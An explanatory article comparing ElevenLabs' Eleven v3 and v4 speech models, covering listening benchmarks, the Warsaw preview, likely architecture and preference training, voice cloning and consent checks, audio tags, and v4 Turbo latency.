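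The paper contains only one clear result for v3, which is that it wasn't among the five best systems for voice identity. Those systems scored between 3.46 and 3.53, so v3 scored no higher than 3.46, but it could have narrowly missed the top five or scored far lower. Ayllon and colleagues don't discuss v3's score for expressiveness, where one would expect it to do best.

They found that speakers became hardest to recognise in strong emotion, in whispers and loud speech, and when the voice switched from one state to another. Users request these same deliveries with v3's audio tags. Some systems kept the voice consistent, but only by performing the requested laugh, gasp or scream weakly. So a high identity score can be a sign of weak expression, and a model that produces a full scream runs a greater risk of sounding like a different person. This might explain some of v3's poor result on the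 Voice Replication Leaderboard, although it's unclear how emotional those seven prompts were.

### What listeners complained about

Askable Labs' *VOICE-H* is the outside test that comes closest to measuring whether v3 sounds emotionally right. Its prompts are quotes from real interviews on emotional topics. Listeners compare synthetic versions of each quote, rate them for naturalness, accuracy and emotion, and explain their ratings in their own words. The benchmark includes the original human recordings as a baseline.

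In September 2026 Askable Labs ranked fifteen models and counted the compliments and complaints in those explanations. v3 scored 11.4 for praise and 19.5 for criticism, a ratio of 0.58. Gemini 3.1 Flash and Simba 3.2, which ranked second and third, also drew more criticism than praise, with ratios of 0.82 and 0.80. The winner, Sonic 3.6, had a much higher ratio of 1.52. Askable Labs found that these ratios matched its ranking almost exactly. v3's ratio was the fourth best, so it probably ranked about fourth overall. That was a better position than in the August arena, even though two of its strongest new rivals took part.

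v3 ranked anywhere from first to last in these tests, mostly because they measured different things. By September it was a little behind the best models in general preference but still near the top for emotional material. It was apparently poor at matching the voices it cloned, which ElevenLabs later promised to improve in v4.

### The Warsaw preview

ElevenLabs first showed v4 publicly on 1 June 2026, at a summit in Warsaw's Teatr Wielki, home of the Polish National Opera. About 2,500 people were due to attend, according to ElevenLabs' *Homecoming*, a post from that day. The company's founders had built their first voice model in the city.

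XYZ's *ElevenLabs wants AI to sound human* describes the demonstration. Staniszewski told the audience that the model was unreleased and that nobody had heard its samples in public before. He then played a dialogue about Warsaw, a city "both old and new at the same time" that was "never standing still". The voices changed accents, whispered, expressed emotion and sang.

v3's audio tags already covered all of this, so Staniszewski was claiming an improvement in degree. He spoke of "voices at a completely new level" and of emotions that had previously been out of reach, and added that the quality would continue to improve. To check this, the audience would have needed to hear v3 perform the same dialogue, and XYZ mentions no such comparison.

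ElevenLabs also chose the samples, and a stage demonstration needs only one good version of a script, so the dialogue showed at most what an unfinished v4 could do on a good attempt. It couldn't show how often v4 did this well, which matters because inconsistency had been one of v3's main weaknesses.

Staniszewski also presented D2, a new dubbing system that takes a different approach to flat delivery. D2 uses the original actor's audio as well as the script, so it can carry the emotion of the performance into the new language. If it works as described, this avoids much of the ambiguity of written lines, but D2, unlike v4, needs an existing performance of the scene.

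Staniszewski presented trust as the business case for expressiveness: "If your AI sounds robotic, there will be no trust in it." He demonstrated a travel assistant that planned a day in Warsaw. His claim is plausible, but Woszczyk and colleagues found that human-likeness made AI assistants less convincing in their role. An assistant that helps to book theatre tickets may not need a wide emotional range.

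At the same event, two employees demonstrated a "new on-device model architecture" that runs offline on consumer hardware. ElevenLabs doesn't connect the architecture with v4 in its summary of the session, so the demonstration isn't evidence of v4's design.

When ElevenLabs previewed v4 at the start of June, v3 was still third in the arena, and five of the seven models that would push it down to tenth came out in June or July. v4 was already good enough to play on stage, so ElevenLabs can't have started work on it in response to that summer's losses. It released the model 17 weeks after the preview.

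## September 2026: what is known about the new architecture of Eleven v4

ElevenLabs released v4 on 28 September 2026 and said little about how it works. In the launch post, Staniszewski and Dabkowski make four claims about the design:

- v4 has an "entirely new architecture".
- It captures a speaker's identity by a new method, which preserves the unique qualities of each voice.
- It takes the context of a whole scene into account, so that speakers in a dialogue respond to what someone has just said.
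- Its audio has higher fidelity and sounds cleaner.

Dabkowski has also mentioned a new post-training stack, or set of tools, and a research discovery that he did not name.

The phrase "entirely new architecture" is the least informative of these. ElevenLabs used nearly the same words for v3, and they could describe a switch from token-by-token generation to gradual refinement, or just a new codec and speaker encoder around a familiar Transformer. The claims about identity, context and post-training are more useful because other developers have published methods for all three. Those methods suggest what ElevenLabs may have done and how it would affect the sound, but v4 may work differently.

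### What ElevenLabs left out

ElevenLabs appears not to have published a paper or model card for v4, or explained its design in a talk. Its developer documentation, *Models*, lists v4's uses, languages and length limits, but not its model type, size or training data. The company also hasn't said how v4 represents audio.

It is just as unclear how v4 Turbo differs internally from v4. ElevenLabs describes it as part of the same model family, according to Releasebot's *Eleven Labs Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's changelog. Developers often make a fast variant by training a smaller network to imitate the large one, which might make the speech less expressive; by cutting the number of refinement steps, which might make the audio rougher; or by starting the speech before the full text has arrived, which leaves less context for the first words. Without knowing which of these methods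 ElevenLabs used, if any, customers can't predict where Turbo will fall short of v4.

Because these details are missing, outsiders also cannot tell why v4 sounds different from v3. Suppose ElevenLabs changed the architecture, the training data and the post-training. To measure what each change contributed, a researcher would ideally train a model for each of the eight combinations of old and new and have listeners compare them. Outsiders can hear only two of the eight, v3 and v4.

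The data could easily matter more than the architecture. Sequoia Capital's *ElevenLabs’ Mati Staniszewski*, which the investor published before v4, says that ElevenLabs had voice coaches label the emotion in its recordings. The company expected good data and labels to protect it from competitors better than an architecture alone would. A model needs many labelled examples to learn what "angrily" sounds like, so if ElevenLabs has labelled a lot more speech since v3, v4 might be more expressive than v3 with any reasonable architecture.

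The higher fidelity probably comes from a new codec (or whatever v4 uses in its place) or from cleaner training recordings. A better codec would also help with cloning. ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning*, a general explanation that doesn't mention v4, says that listeners hear a clone "through the lens of the model's voice codec". If the codec discards the slight rasp in someone's voice, the clone will lack it, whatever method the model uses to capture the speaker's identity.

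### Separating a voice from its mood

For an instant clone, ElevenLabs gives the model the speaker's recording as an extra input each time it generates speech, without changing the model. The company warns that a voice cloned this way from calm narration may sound different when it expresses strong emotion.

A recording contains both the speaker's identity and their mood. If a narrator speaks low and slowly, one clip doesn't show the model whether that is their usual voice or their mood that day. That may be why the systems that Ayllon and colleagues tested tended either to produce weak screams or to stop sounding like the same person.

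One remedy is to give the model a calm clip of a person during training and have it reproduce an angry sentence by the same person. Only the qualities that the two recordings share help with this, so the speaker encoder learns to keep those and drop the rest. This requires many recordings of the same people in different moods, which are much rarer than audiobooks.

*IndexTTS2* (2025), a paper from the Chinese video platform Bilibili, describes a more direct method. Its model can take the voice from one recording and the emotion from another, even if different people are speaking. To separate voice from emotion, the researchers train a small classifier to recognise the speaker from the emotion input. They then reverse the classifier's training signal before it reaches the component that encodes the emotion. This trains the component to make the classifier fail, which it can do only by removing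 clues to who is speaking.

If v4's "new method" resembles either of these, the improvement should be easiest to hear in shouts, whispers and sobs, and may be hardly noticeable in neutral narration. Even with perfect separation, a calm recording doesn't reveal how the speaker screams. The model has to infer that from other speakers with similar voices, and the result may convince a stranger but sound wrong to the speaker's family.

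### Using the whole scene

Staniszewski and Dabkowski contrast v4's dialogue with "stitching together isolated lines". That fairly describes ElevenLabs' older models but not v3, which already had a mode that generated a whole conversation as one recording. So for dialogue, v4 must either use the context better or use more of it.

A speech model can use two kinds of context. The surrounding text shows what the scene is about, and the earlier audio shows how the other speaker delivered their line. Suppose one character says "You came back" and another answers "Of course I did." The answer should sound warm if the first line sounded relieved and defensive if it sounded like an accusation, but the script is the same in both cases.

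Sesame, an American start-up, described a model that uses both kinds of context in *Crossing the uncanny valley of conversational voice* (2025). The model receives the text and audio of the earlier turns in order, followed by the text of the new line, and then generates the audio for that line. In Sesame's tests, listeners had no clear preference between the model and real recordings when they heard single lines without context, but they preferred the real recordings when they heard the preceding conversation first. So even a model built to use context could sound human on single lines and still respond less fittingly than a person, which tests of isolated clips would have missed.

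The best clue about v4's architecture is a feature ElevenLabs added on launch day. According to Releasebot, developers requesting dialogue can now include the text before or after it, as well as the IDs of related requests, so that the new audio continues smoothly from the old. The system may use the IDs to retrieve the earlier audio, or for something simpler, such as matching the loudness. The feature helps live voice agents less, because they often have to start speaking a sentence before the language model has written the next one.

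ElevenLabs has also increased how much text v4 accepts. The limit was 10,000 characters at first, twice v3's limit. In late November 2026 the company raised it to 100,000, or about 100 minutes of audio, according to its changelog entry *Swift SDK v4*. At the 25 audio tokens per second of MiniMax's system, 100 minutes would take 150,000 tokens, plus roughly 25,000 for the text. That is a long context for a model, but a lower rate would shorten it. Microsoft's *VibeVoice Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that needs only 7.5 steps per second, so 90 minutes of conversation between up to four speakers takes about 40,000 steps.

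The higher limit doesn't show that v4 takes in 100 minutes at once. ElevenLabs didn't announce a new version of the model along with it, and may split long scripts into pieces and carry a little context from one to the next. A user could check this by having a character lie in chapter one and listening for whether the narrator's tone changes when the lie comes up an hour later. In its documentation, ElevenLabs promises only that v4 reliably preserves the speaker over long texts, not that it understands a long story.

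### Training on what listeners prefer

Dabkowski's "post-training stack" could cover many things, but in an expressive speech model it is most likely used for training on people's preferences. Listeners can easily choose the better of two clips, even though nobody has a formula for good acting.

*No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, the 2025 paper in which rewarding accurate transcription led to monotone speech, also describes such a remedy. The researchers had people compare pairs of clips, a few hundred pairs per round, and trained the model on their choices. In a test on Korean call-centre conversations, listeners preferred the resulting model to the monotone one and to strong commercial systems, and its transcription accuracy stayed competitive. This kind of post-training therefore needs little data, and a company the size of ElevenLabs could repeat it for many languages and styles.

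The researchers used a method called direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It builds on the same Bradley–Terry model that turns arena votes into ratings. Let *p*(A) be the probability that the model produces clip A, and *p*₀(A) the probability before post-training. The method adjusts the model until the expression

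1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), with *d* = *β* · [ln(*p*(A)/*p*₀(A)) − ln(*p*(B)/*p*₀(B))],

matches how often listeners prefer clip A to clip B. In other words, the model becomes more likely to produce the clips that people chose and less likely to produce the ones they rejected. The constant *β* determines how far it may move from where it started. A low *β* allows large changes.

A toy case shows what this does to the sound. Suppose a model delivers a sentence in a lively way half of the time and in a restrained way the other half, and that listeners prefer the lively version in 75% of comparisons, or three to one. After ideal training, the odds of a lively delivery are 3^(1/*β*) to one:

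| *β* | Odds of a lively delivery | Share of lively deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 59,049 to 1 | more than 99.99% |

With a low *β*, a moderate preference turns into a near-certainty. Each clip still sounds like something a person might do, unlike the flat speech of older models that averaged over all deliveries. But the model delivers a line in almost the same way every time, and the quarter of listeners who preferred restraint rarely get it. If ElevenLabs trained v4 this way, it should produce fewer bad takes than v3 and livelier speech by default, though perhaps with less variety between takes. A user could check by generating the same line twenty times with each model.

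Preference training would also make v4's results in listening tests harder to interpret. A model trained on listeners' choices between short clips should win when other listeners choose between short clips. That would be a real improvement, but it might not extend to qualities the training comparisons didn't cover, such as whether a performance stays good over a whole chapter.

ElevenLabs plans to offer this sort of training to its customers. *Building the interaction layer for AI* (Murphy, 2026), the company's report on its New York summit in November, includes Staniszewski's announcement that businesses will be able to fine-tune ElevenLabs' voice models in the coming months, using data from their own deployments and a metric of their choice, such as customer satisfaction. Staniszewski compared this to each company having its own reinforcement-learning stack. The plan suggests that ElevenLabs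 has post-training tools it can reuse, but not that it used them for v4. The choice of metric will matter, since a company that rewards short calls might well end up with an agent that sounds rushed.

### Cloning from ten seconds of speech

The day after the launch, the Turkish technology site Webrazzi reported in *ElevenLabs, 90'dan fazla dili destekleyen Eleven v4 ve v4 Turbo'yu tanıttı* (2026) that v4 can clone a voice from a ten-second recording. ElevenLabs makes the same claim for its instant clones in general, but ten seconds is only the minimum. ElevenLabs recommends one to two minutes for a good clone in its upload instructions, and its *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes* gives one to five minutes as the usual length.

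At the speaking rate assumed in ElevenLabs' documentation, ten seconds of speech contains fewer than thirty words. That is enough to capture the pitch and timbre of a voice, but it probably covers only one mood and misses some of the language's rarer sounds. The model has to infer the rest from what it learned from other speakers. This should work best for ordinary voices, and ElevenLabs warns that instant cloning may not work well for unique voices or uncommon accents.

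Some competitors have similar requirements. *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's model, which came out the week before v4, needs 30 seconds of audio to clone a voice. These minimums don't measure how closely the clones resemble the speakers, since a developer can lower the minimum by changing a line in the upload form.

ElevenLabs claims that v4 fixes v3's worst documented weakness, the fidelity of its voice clones, but there seems to be no independent test of this yet. Hume's likeness ranking, in which v3 came last, appeared 18 days before v4's release. The Controlled Voice Arena uses clones but doesn't measure likeness.

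### Professional clones and the strength setting

Professional clones, which need at least 30 minutes of a person's speech, were a weak point of v3. The company addressed this faster with v4, but not by launch. According to Releasebot's notes, fine-tuning on v4 became available to every workspace on 2 November, five weeks after the model came out.

Until then, some of ElevenLabs' advice suggested the opposite. On launch day, it let developers run a professional clone in its instant version "to reduce latency or improve expressiveness". But in its general explanation of cloning, the company says that professional clones handle emotional range better. Presumably that explanation describes older models, or fine-tuning makes a voice stick more closely to its recordings.

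On 26 October ElevenLabs added clone_strength, a setting from 0 to 1 that controls how closely a professional clone on v4 follows its training recordings. The company recommends 0 for most purposes. On the dialogue endpoints, the setting also determines whether the clone runs as a professional or an instant one, but the changelog doesn't include the value at which it switches.

ElevenLabs hasn't explained how the setting works, but there is a standard way to build one. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights from *W* to *W* + Δ*W*, and a developer can store Δ*W* separately and apply only part of it:

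weights in use = *W* + *c* · Δ*W*

At *c* = 1 the clone uses all of its fine-tuning on the speaker's recordings, and at *c* = 0 it uses only the ordinary model, like an instant clone. If clone_strength works like this, ElevenLabs is advising most owners of professional clones not to use the fine-tuning at all. The more charitable explanation is that v4's instant cloning is now so good that the extra training rarely helps. The other is that likeness still conflicts with expression, and the company now lets each customer choose the balance. An actor who sells their voice could find out which is true by having friends compare the same emotional lines at 0, 0.5 and 1.

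### Ninety-one languages

ElevenLabs' documentation now lists 91 languages for v4 and 85 for v3, a smaller increase than its advertised figures of more than 90 and more than 70 suggest. An older help page lists 74 for v3. The v4 list adds nine languages: Amharic, Fula, Kamba, Lao, Luganda, Shona, Sorani Kurdish, Wolof and Zulu. It lacks three that are on the v3 list: Chichewa, Irish and Yoruba. ElevenLabs introduces both lists with "including", so v4 may speak them anyway, but a customer who needs Yoruba, which has tens of millions of speakers, should test it before switching.

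ElevenLabs gives no quality figures for individual languages. Staniszewski and Dabkowski write that v4 better captures the rhythm, emotion and delivery of each language, and note that people address an elderly stranger differently in Japan and in Italy. To learn such differences as well as a language's sounds, a model must be trained on enough natural conversation in that language, and such recordings are scarce for Kamba or Asturian.

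### The drifting accent

Staniszewski and Dabkowski also claim that a voice recorded in one language can speak any of the others with a native accent, and that it "no longer drifts back toward its source accent" during a generation.

Models that generate speech token by token are prone to carrying a speaker's accent into another language and strengthening it as they go. The speaker's recording contains their accent as well as their timbre, so it pulls the pronunciation towards the original language from the start. The model then continues from its own audio, so if the first sentence has a trace of the accent, the model reproduces it as part of the speaker's voice and adds a little more.

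Even a weak pull toward the original accent adds up over many sentences. Suppose that each sentence moves the voice 5% of the remaining distance back to that accent. After *n* sentences it has covered 1 − 0.95^*n* of the distance, which is 5% after one sentence, 64% after twenty and 92% after fifty. Few listeners would notice the change after one sentence, so a short demo can't confirm the claim. The Catalan sample in the launch post is a single sentence. A proper test would compare the first and last minutes of a long recording.

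Better separation of the speaker's identity from everything else would address the cause, since a speaker input that contains no accent can't shift the accent of the voice. A developer can also restate the target language throughout the text, or use post-training to penalise recordings that end with a stronger accent than they began with. A change of architecture might help too, because a model that refines a whole passage at once doesn't build each part from the speech it has just generated. Any of these approaches would fit ElevenLabs' description.

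Removing the accent can make a voice less recognisable, because many people are known partly by their accent. A Polish actor's clone speaking flawless American English may sound less like the actor to English speakers who know their films. ElevenLabs treats accent as part of the language and the rest of the voice as part of the speaker, which suits dubbing and customer service. The company relies on the feature in its own live translation service, which speaks the translation in a voice the customer chooses and has used v4 Turbo by default since October.

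### Checks on consent

ElevenLabs allows customers to clone only their own voice or one they have verified rights to use. Its main safeguard is Voice Captcha, a check that the person requesting the clone is the person in the recordings. For a professional clone, ElevenLabs advises users to do the check with equipment and a tone similar to those used in their samples. Anyone who fails has to wait 24 hours or contact support.

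ElevenLabs is less clear about whether instant clones require verification. In its general explanation of cloning, the company writes that both kinds include a verification step, but in its answer to whether users can clone any voice, it mentions Voice Captcha only for professional clones. Instant cloning is easier to abuse because far more people have ten seconds of clean speech online than half an hour. Google requires a consent check before Gemini 3.8 TTS clones a voice from its 30-second recording, according to Constantin.

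ElevenLabs admits that verification can show that the requester was present and took part, but can't guarantee that the recording is theirs. The company's terms make the customer responsible for having permission.

In November ElevenLabs released a test version of a tool that checks audio for the company's watermark. When the tool can identify a recording, it returns which model generated it and when, but never which account. So someone who finds a fake of their own voice may be able to prove that it came from ElevenLabs, but will need the company's help to find out who made it.

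## Directing a performance in Eleven v4 and in Eleven v3

The same audio tags work with v3 and v4, according to ElevenLabs' user guide, *Text to Speech*. Most of the improvement ElevenLabs claims is in how well v4 responds to instructions that v3 already accepted. The only new controls are in the voice settings.

| Control | Eleven v3 | Eleven v4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion and delivery tags | Yes | Same tags | More reliable |
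| Free descriptions | Mostly short phrases | Longer descriptions too | More reliable, and ElevenLabs encourages more detail |
| Sound effects | Yes | Yes | No new control |
| Phonetic spelling | Yes | Yes | More reliable |
| Punctuation and capitals | Yes | Yes | None |
| Exact pauses, speed slider | No | No | None |
| Stability | Three positions in the alpha | 0 to 100% | Finer control |
| Similarity | No | Yes | New |
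| Clone Strength | No | Professional clones only | New |
| Several speakers | Yes | Yes | More responsive dialogue |

"More reliable" and "more responsive" are ElevenLabs' own descriptions, not the results of outside tests.

### How a tag works

*What are Audio Tags*, an ElevenLabs guide by Limebear, explains that the model reads a tag along with the rest of the script, so emotion needs no separate setting. A tag can name a feeling or a sound, or set a whole manner of speaking, as in ElevenLabs' examples [auctioneer] and [wrestling match].

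Runware's *Directing voice with audio tags*, a third-party guide to v3, explains that each tag sets the delivery of the text after it. But there is no closing tag to end the effect, and ElevenLabs doesn't define how far it reaches. In one of the sample scripts in ElevenLabs' *Best practices*, a character whose voice has been glitching recovers with the tag [pause, then normally]. It's probably safest to write a new tag like this wherever a mood should stop.

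Other influences on the delivery, such as the words and the voice, can also outweigh the tag. Suppose that the words "Get out of my house!" make a shout four times as likely as a whisper, and that using a voice cloned from a sports commentator raises those odds fivefold. If these influences simply multiply, [whispers] has to shift the odds towards a whisper by a factor of more than twenty to make it the likelier result. With a neutral line and a soft-spoken voice, a much weaker effect is enough. Real models may not combine influences this neatly, but something like this would explain why a tag can work in one script and fail in the next.

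ElevenLabs says that tags can now move a voice further from its usual delivery. It told v3 users not to expect a shout from a whispering voice. The current *Best practices*, ElevenLabs' prompting guide for both models, says v4 should be able to follow [whispering] even with a voice that has never whispered, though less reliably. But it also keeps the v3 version's warning that "a hyped voice won't whisper convincingly". Perhaps nobody updated that sentence, or perhaps it is still true often enough to keep. ElevenLabs' user guide still ranks the choice of voice above the choice of model, so v4 with an unsuitable voice may well do worse than v3 with a suitable one.

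Users who don't want to write tags can press "Enhance" on the ElevenLabs website, and a language model will add them. ElevenLabs publishes that model's instructions, which forbid it to change words, add sound effects, or choose tags that contradict the meaning of a line. So a user who wants a kind sentence delivered cruelly will probably have to tag it by hand.

### Emotions and free descriptions

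The current guide to v4 suggests the same tags as the August 2025 guide to v3, including [sarcastic], [wheezing] and [fart], so v4 offers no new tags for emotion and delivery.

Free descriptions are a less clear case. At v4's launch, Staniszewski and Dabkowski gave [said angrily in French accent] as an example of what users can write. But v3 already accepted accents, and ElevenLabs' *Eleven v3 Audio Tags* lists some from Scottish to Southern US. A v3 user could have asked for the same thing by combining [angry] with [French accent]. The v3 guide also contained the phrase [with genuine belly laugh], so v3 wasn't limited to single words.

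The guides recommend a different style for v4 than for v3. Runware told v3 users to pick a keyword and not to describe the reading. ElevenLabs' examples for v4 include [Low, steady voice, restrained urgency] and [Voice rising into firm resolve]. The second describes a change during a line, which a keyword like [determined] can't express. ElevenLabs says its v4 techniques also apply to v3, so v3 may follow such descriptions too, but less often.

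Descriptions outside brackets also affect both models. If the script contains "she said, her voice trembling with sadness", the line before it should sound sad, but the model also reads the description aloud. That suits an audiobook, where the narrator would say those words anyway, but a game developer has to cut them out of the recording.

### Sound effects

Staniszewski and Dabkowski also mention [light rain] and [phone buzzing]. These sound effects aren't a new kind of control either. Eleven v3 could already produce gunshots and applause, and ElevenLabs now lists [leaves rustling] and [gentle footsteps] for both models.

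Because v4 learned to generate both speech and sound effects, it occasionally produces one when the user asked for the other. For example, [thunderous] might produce thunder instead of a thunderous voice. ElevenLabs advises users to describe the voice explicitly, as in [low, gravelly voice], and says it is still working to make v4 follow tags more reliably.

ElevenLabs doesn't explain whether [light rain] produces a few seconds of rain before the line or steady rain underneath it, so adding the sound afterwards is safer for a scene that needs a constant background. The company's audio effects can loop café or city noise under finished speech, or make the voice sound as if it's in a large hall or on a phone call. These effects are applied to the recording, so they don't depend on how the model handles the script. A user can also generate the rain separately and mix it in, so that an editor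 can later turn it down without changing the voice.

### Pronunciation and pauses

To set how v4 pronounces a word, a user writes it between slashes in the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), a standard set of symbols for speech sounds. For example, Siobhan is written /ʃɪˈvɔːn/, where the small vertical mark comes before the stressed syllable. ElevenLabs says v3 also supports IPA natively, but it calls IPA in v4 "more consistent than in previous models". It warns that results still vary with the voice and the phrase.

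One of ElevenLabs' own examples can test whether v4 follows phonetic symbols. It spells glucose as /ɡluːˈkoʊs/ and insulin as /ˌɪnsjəˈlɪn/, with the main stress on the last syllable, although English speakers stress the first. A model that follows the symbols should say "gluCOSE" and "insuLIN". If v4 pronounces both words normally, it has replaced the specified pronunciation with the usual one. Most users would welcome that here, but not when they are specifying how to pronounce an unusual surname.

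Neither model offers precise control over timing. With Multilingual v2, a user can insert a pause of, say, 1.5 seconds using SSML (Speech Synthesis Markup Language), an older standard for marking up scripts, but v3 and v4 don't support SSML. Limebear suggests instead using [pause] or an ellipsis for a break, [slowly] or [rushed] for pace, [excited] for a higher pitch and [sorrowful] for a lower one.

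These are poor substitutes when a user wants to change only one thing. [excited] changes the mood and probably also the pace and loudness, while the SSML instruction for higher pitch specifies only the pitch. ElevenLabs warns that an ellipsis usually adds some hesitation or nervousness along with the pause. Capitals add emphasis as they did in v3.

So an advertiser whose script must last exactly thirty seconds may find the older model easier to work with. ElevenLabs calls its current techniques a stopgap until it finishes a feature called Director's Mode, but doesn't say when that will be.

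### Voice settings

The stability setting, which had three positions in the v3 alpha, is a continuous scale in v4. ElevenLabs extended this scale to its visual Flows editor in November 2026.

Eleven v4 seems to have the same trade-off between expression and consistency as v3. jambonz's *ElevenLabs*, a guide for developers who connect the models to phone systems, reports that lower stability makes both models follow tags more closely. Lower stability also makes the performance less predictable.

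Similarity controls how closely the speech matches the original voice. Older ElevenLabs models had it, v3 lacked it, and v4 has it again. At high values, the model may also copy hiss or background noise from a poor recording. But jambonz says that v3 and v4 ignore every voice setting except stability on its streaming connection, so similarity has no effect there.

jambonz also found that ElevenLabs' streaming service rejects some older voices outright if the text contains any tag. One of them is Rachel, the voice that Hume's researchers used for v3 in their benchmark. During a call, the stream then fails and another company's voice takes over, if the developer has set one up. It's worth testing a voice with a tagged sentence before putting it on the phone.

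In October, ElevenLabs added Clone Strength, a setting for professional clones. The company now says that lower values smooth the voice slightly and allow "more performance flexibility", while higher values keep the delivery closer to the training recordings. This supports the explanation that ElevenLabs recommends a value of 0 because likeness and expression still conflict in v4. If an owner raises the setting to preserve an unusual accent, tags will probably have less effect.

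### A scene with two speakers

In the dialogue mode of both models, the user puts each tag inside the turn it should affect. The user writes an interruption by ending one line with a dash and starting the next with [jumping in] or [overlapping]. ElevenLabs doesn't specify whether the two voices overlap in the audio.

Take two burglars outside a museum at night. Ana has just noticed that the alarm is off, and she doesn't yet know why.

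| Speaker | Marked up for v3 | Marked up for v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | [whispers] Shivawn, the alarm is off. | [light rain] [hushed, out of breath] /ʃɪˈvɔːn/, the alarm is off. |
| Siobhan | [calm] I know… I turned it off. | [calm, faintly amused, Irish accent] I know… I turned it off. |
| Ana | [whispers][angry] You did WHAT? | [furious whisper, afraid of being heard] You did WHAT? |

With v3, the user should cast Ana with a voice recorded at close to a whisper. Her second line is the hardest because the words and capitals suggest a shout, while the tag indicates the opposite. The v3 script is only 99 characters long, and ElevenLabs recommended more than 250 for the alpha, so a user of that version would have had to expect noticeable differences between takes. The spelling "Shivawn" is an example of respelling, a workaround that ElevenLabs suggests for names in general.

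Going by what ElevenLabs says about v4, Ana should whisper even if her voice never has, and the name should be pronounced correctly more often. But [out of breath] might produce a few seconds of panting instead of a breathless voice, and the ellipsis might make Siobhan sound nervous, which would spoil her amusement. ElevenLabs still advises generating several versions with v4, as it does with v3.

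The two scripts differ mainly in style, and v3 should accept most of the v4 version. The fairest comparison would therefore be to generate the v4 script many times with each model, using the same voices.

### How long a scene can be

When a script exceeds the character limit, the user has to split it into several requests, and every additional request creates a join at which the mood, pace or loudness can jump. A script of 100,000 characters, which makes a short audiobook of about 100 minutes, shows how much the limits matter:

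| Limit per request | Requests | Joins |
|---|---|---|
| v3 in 2025: 3,000 | 34 | 33 |
| v3 later: 5,000 | 20 | 19 |
| v4 at launch: 10,000 | 10 | 9 |
| v4 since late November 2026: 100,000 | 1 | 0 |

The higher limit helps narration much more than dialogue between characters, because it applies to ordinary text-to-speech requests. For dialogue, ElevenLabs advises developers to keep the turns in each request to a total of 2,000 characters with either model. At that length, the same script would need 50 requests, with 49 joins between them.

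Detailed directions use up this allowance quickly. In the burglars' v4 script, tags and the spaces after them take up 115 of 180 characters. At that rate, 2,000 characters hold only about 45 seconds of speech. A long argument between two speakers is therefore still a series of short pieces, though the context features that ElevenLabs added to its dialogue requests at v4's launch should make the joins less noticeable.

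Even for narration, a single long request has drawbacks. If the model misreads a sentence in minute 70, the user has to generate everything again or patch the recording. ElevenLabs recommends its Studio editor for anything longer than a few thousand characters. When v4's limit was still 10,000 characters, ElevenLabs recommended Multilingual v2 for the most stable long-form output.

### Does v4 follow directions more accurately?

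Staniszewski and Dabkowski write that v4 follows tags and descriptions more accurately than earlier models, "so the delivery you describe is what you get". ElevenLabs is more careful in its prompting guide, where it calls the tags "not perfect yet" and says that, from early testing, they seem "to work quite well" with voices that have never whispered or shouted.

ElevenLabs doesn't appear to have published a figure for this. The listening tests it cites for v4 measure only which model people prefer.

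A success rate would be very useful, because small differences add up over a scene. Suppose that a scene has ten tags and that the model follows each one independently with the same probability:

| Success rate per tag | Chance that all ten work | Average number of takes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 9.3 |
| 90% | 35% | 2.9 |
| 95% | 60% | 1.7 |

If v3 follows 80% of tags and v4 follows 90%, a director needs about three takes instead of nine to get every tag right in a passage with ten tags. These rates are invented, and in practice failures probably cluster around certain voices and tags, but a modest improvement per tag could easily make v4 feel like a different product. Long requests will still almost always contain a mistake. Even if 95% of tags work, a chapter with 200 tags has about ten that don't.

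Published benchmarks only partly measure how well tags work. The expressiveness tests in Hume's *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* come close to testing what tags are for, but Hume published them in July, before v4 came out. The listening test in the MOSS-VoiceGenerator paper covered instruction-following, but that system uses the instruction to create a new voice rather than direct an existing one. Both benchmarks depend on human judgement of the overall delivery. A test of v4's tags would also have to check whether the delivery changed at the right word, whether the voice still sounded like the same person, and whether a requested sound, such as rain, was audible.

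A studio could run a simple version of this test itself. It would write a set of tagged lines, generate them with both models in the same voices, and have listeners who can't see the tags pick the delivery they hear from a list. With 200 clips per model, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 percentage points, small enough to distinguish success rates of 80% and 90%. With 20 clips per model, the margin is about 22 points, too large to detect that difference reliably.

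### Fine-tuning

In New York on 11 November, Staniszewski announced fine-tuning for businesses that would train a model towards a result the customer chooses. It isn't clear whether this will include v4. The fine-tuning already available on v4 and v4 Turbo only makes a professional clone sound more like one person.

v4 Turbo would be an obvious candidate, because new agents on ElevenLabs' platform use it by default. If the plan does extend to v4 and customers can really choose any metric, a game studio could use its directors' choices between takes as training data, and so teach the model what that studio means by [furious whisper].

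## Eleven v4 Turbo: expressive speech at conversational speed, and its price

A caller talking to a voice agent hears every delay as silence. Streaming shortens the wait because the model sends the first piece of audio as soon as it is ready and generates the rest while the caller listens. As long as the model generates audio faster than the audio plays, the caller waits only for the first piece.

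With v3, this wait was too long because of the model's larger network and more detailed codec.

### What live agents used before v4

Staniszewski and Dabkowski write that many companies settled for competent but monotone agents. ElevenLabs' developer guide, *Voice agent latency optimization*, recommended Flash v2.5. Flash is less expressive in exchange for speed, and it also leaves text normalisation off by default to save time. ElevenLabs warns that it may therefore misread phone numbers, dates and currencies. Developers can turn normalisation on or have the agent's language model write numbers out as words.

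But from February 2026 there was a middle option, Eleven v3 Conversational. ElevenLabs says in *Introducing Expressive Mode for ElevenAgents* that this model remembers the context of earlier turns and that customers can have it speak more calmly to a worried caller. The company released the model with a new turn-taking system, which infers emotion from signs like a sudden rise in speaking pace and uses that emotion to decide when the agent should speak or wait.

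Coval, a company that tests voice AI, continuously times such models from the request to the first audible sound. Gradium (2026), a competitor of ElevenLabs, published Coval's results for 8 September, three weeks before v4 came out. These are some of them:

| Model | Median delay | 95th percentile | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluxions vui | 51 ms | 96 ms | 5.3% |
| Inworld TTS Flash 2 | 75 ms | 111 ms | 5.3% |
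| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | 185 ms | 225 ms | 6.5% |
| Eleven v3 Conversational | 320 ms | 393 ms | 4.3% |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 440 ms | 696 ms | 5.3% |

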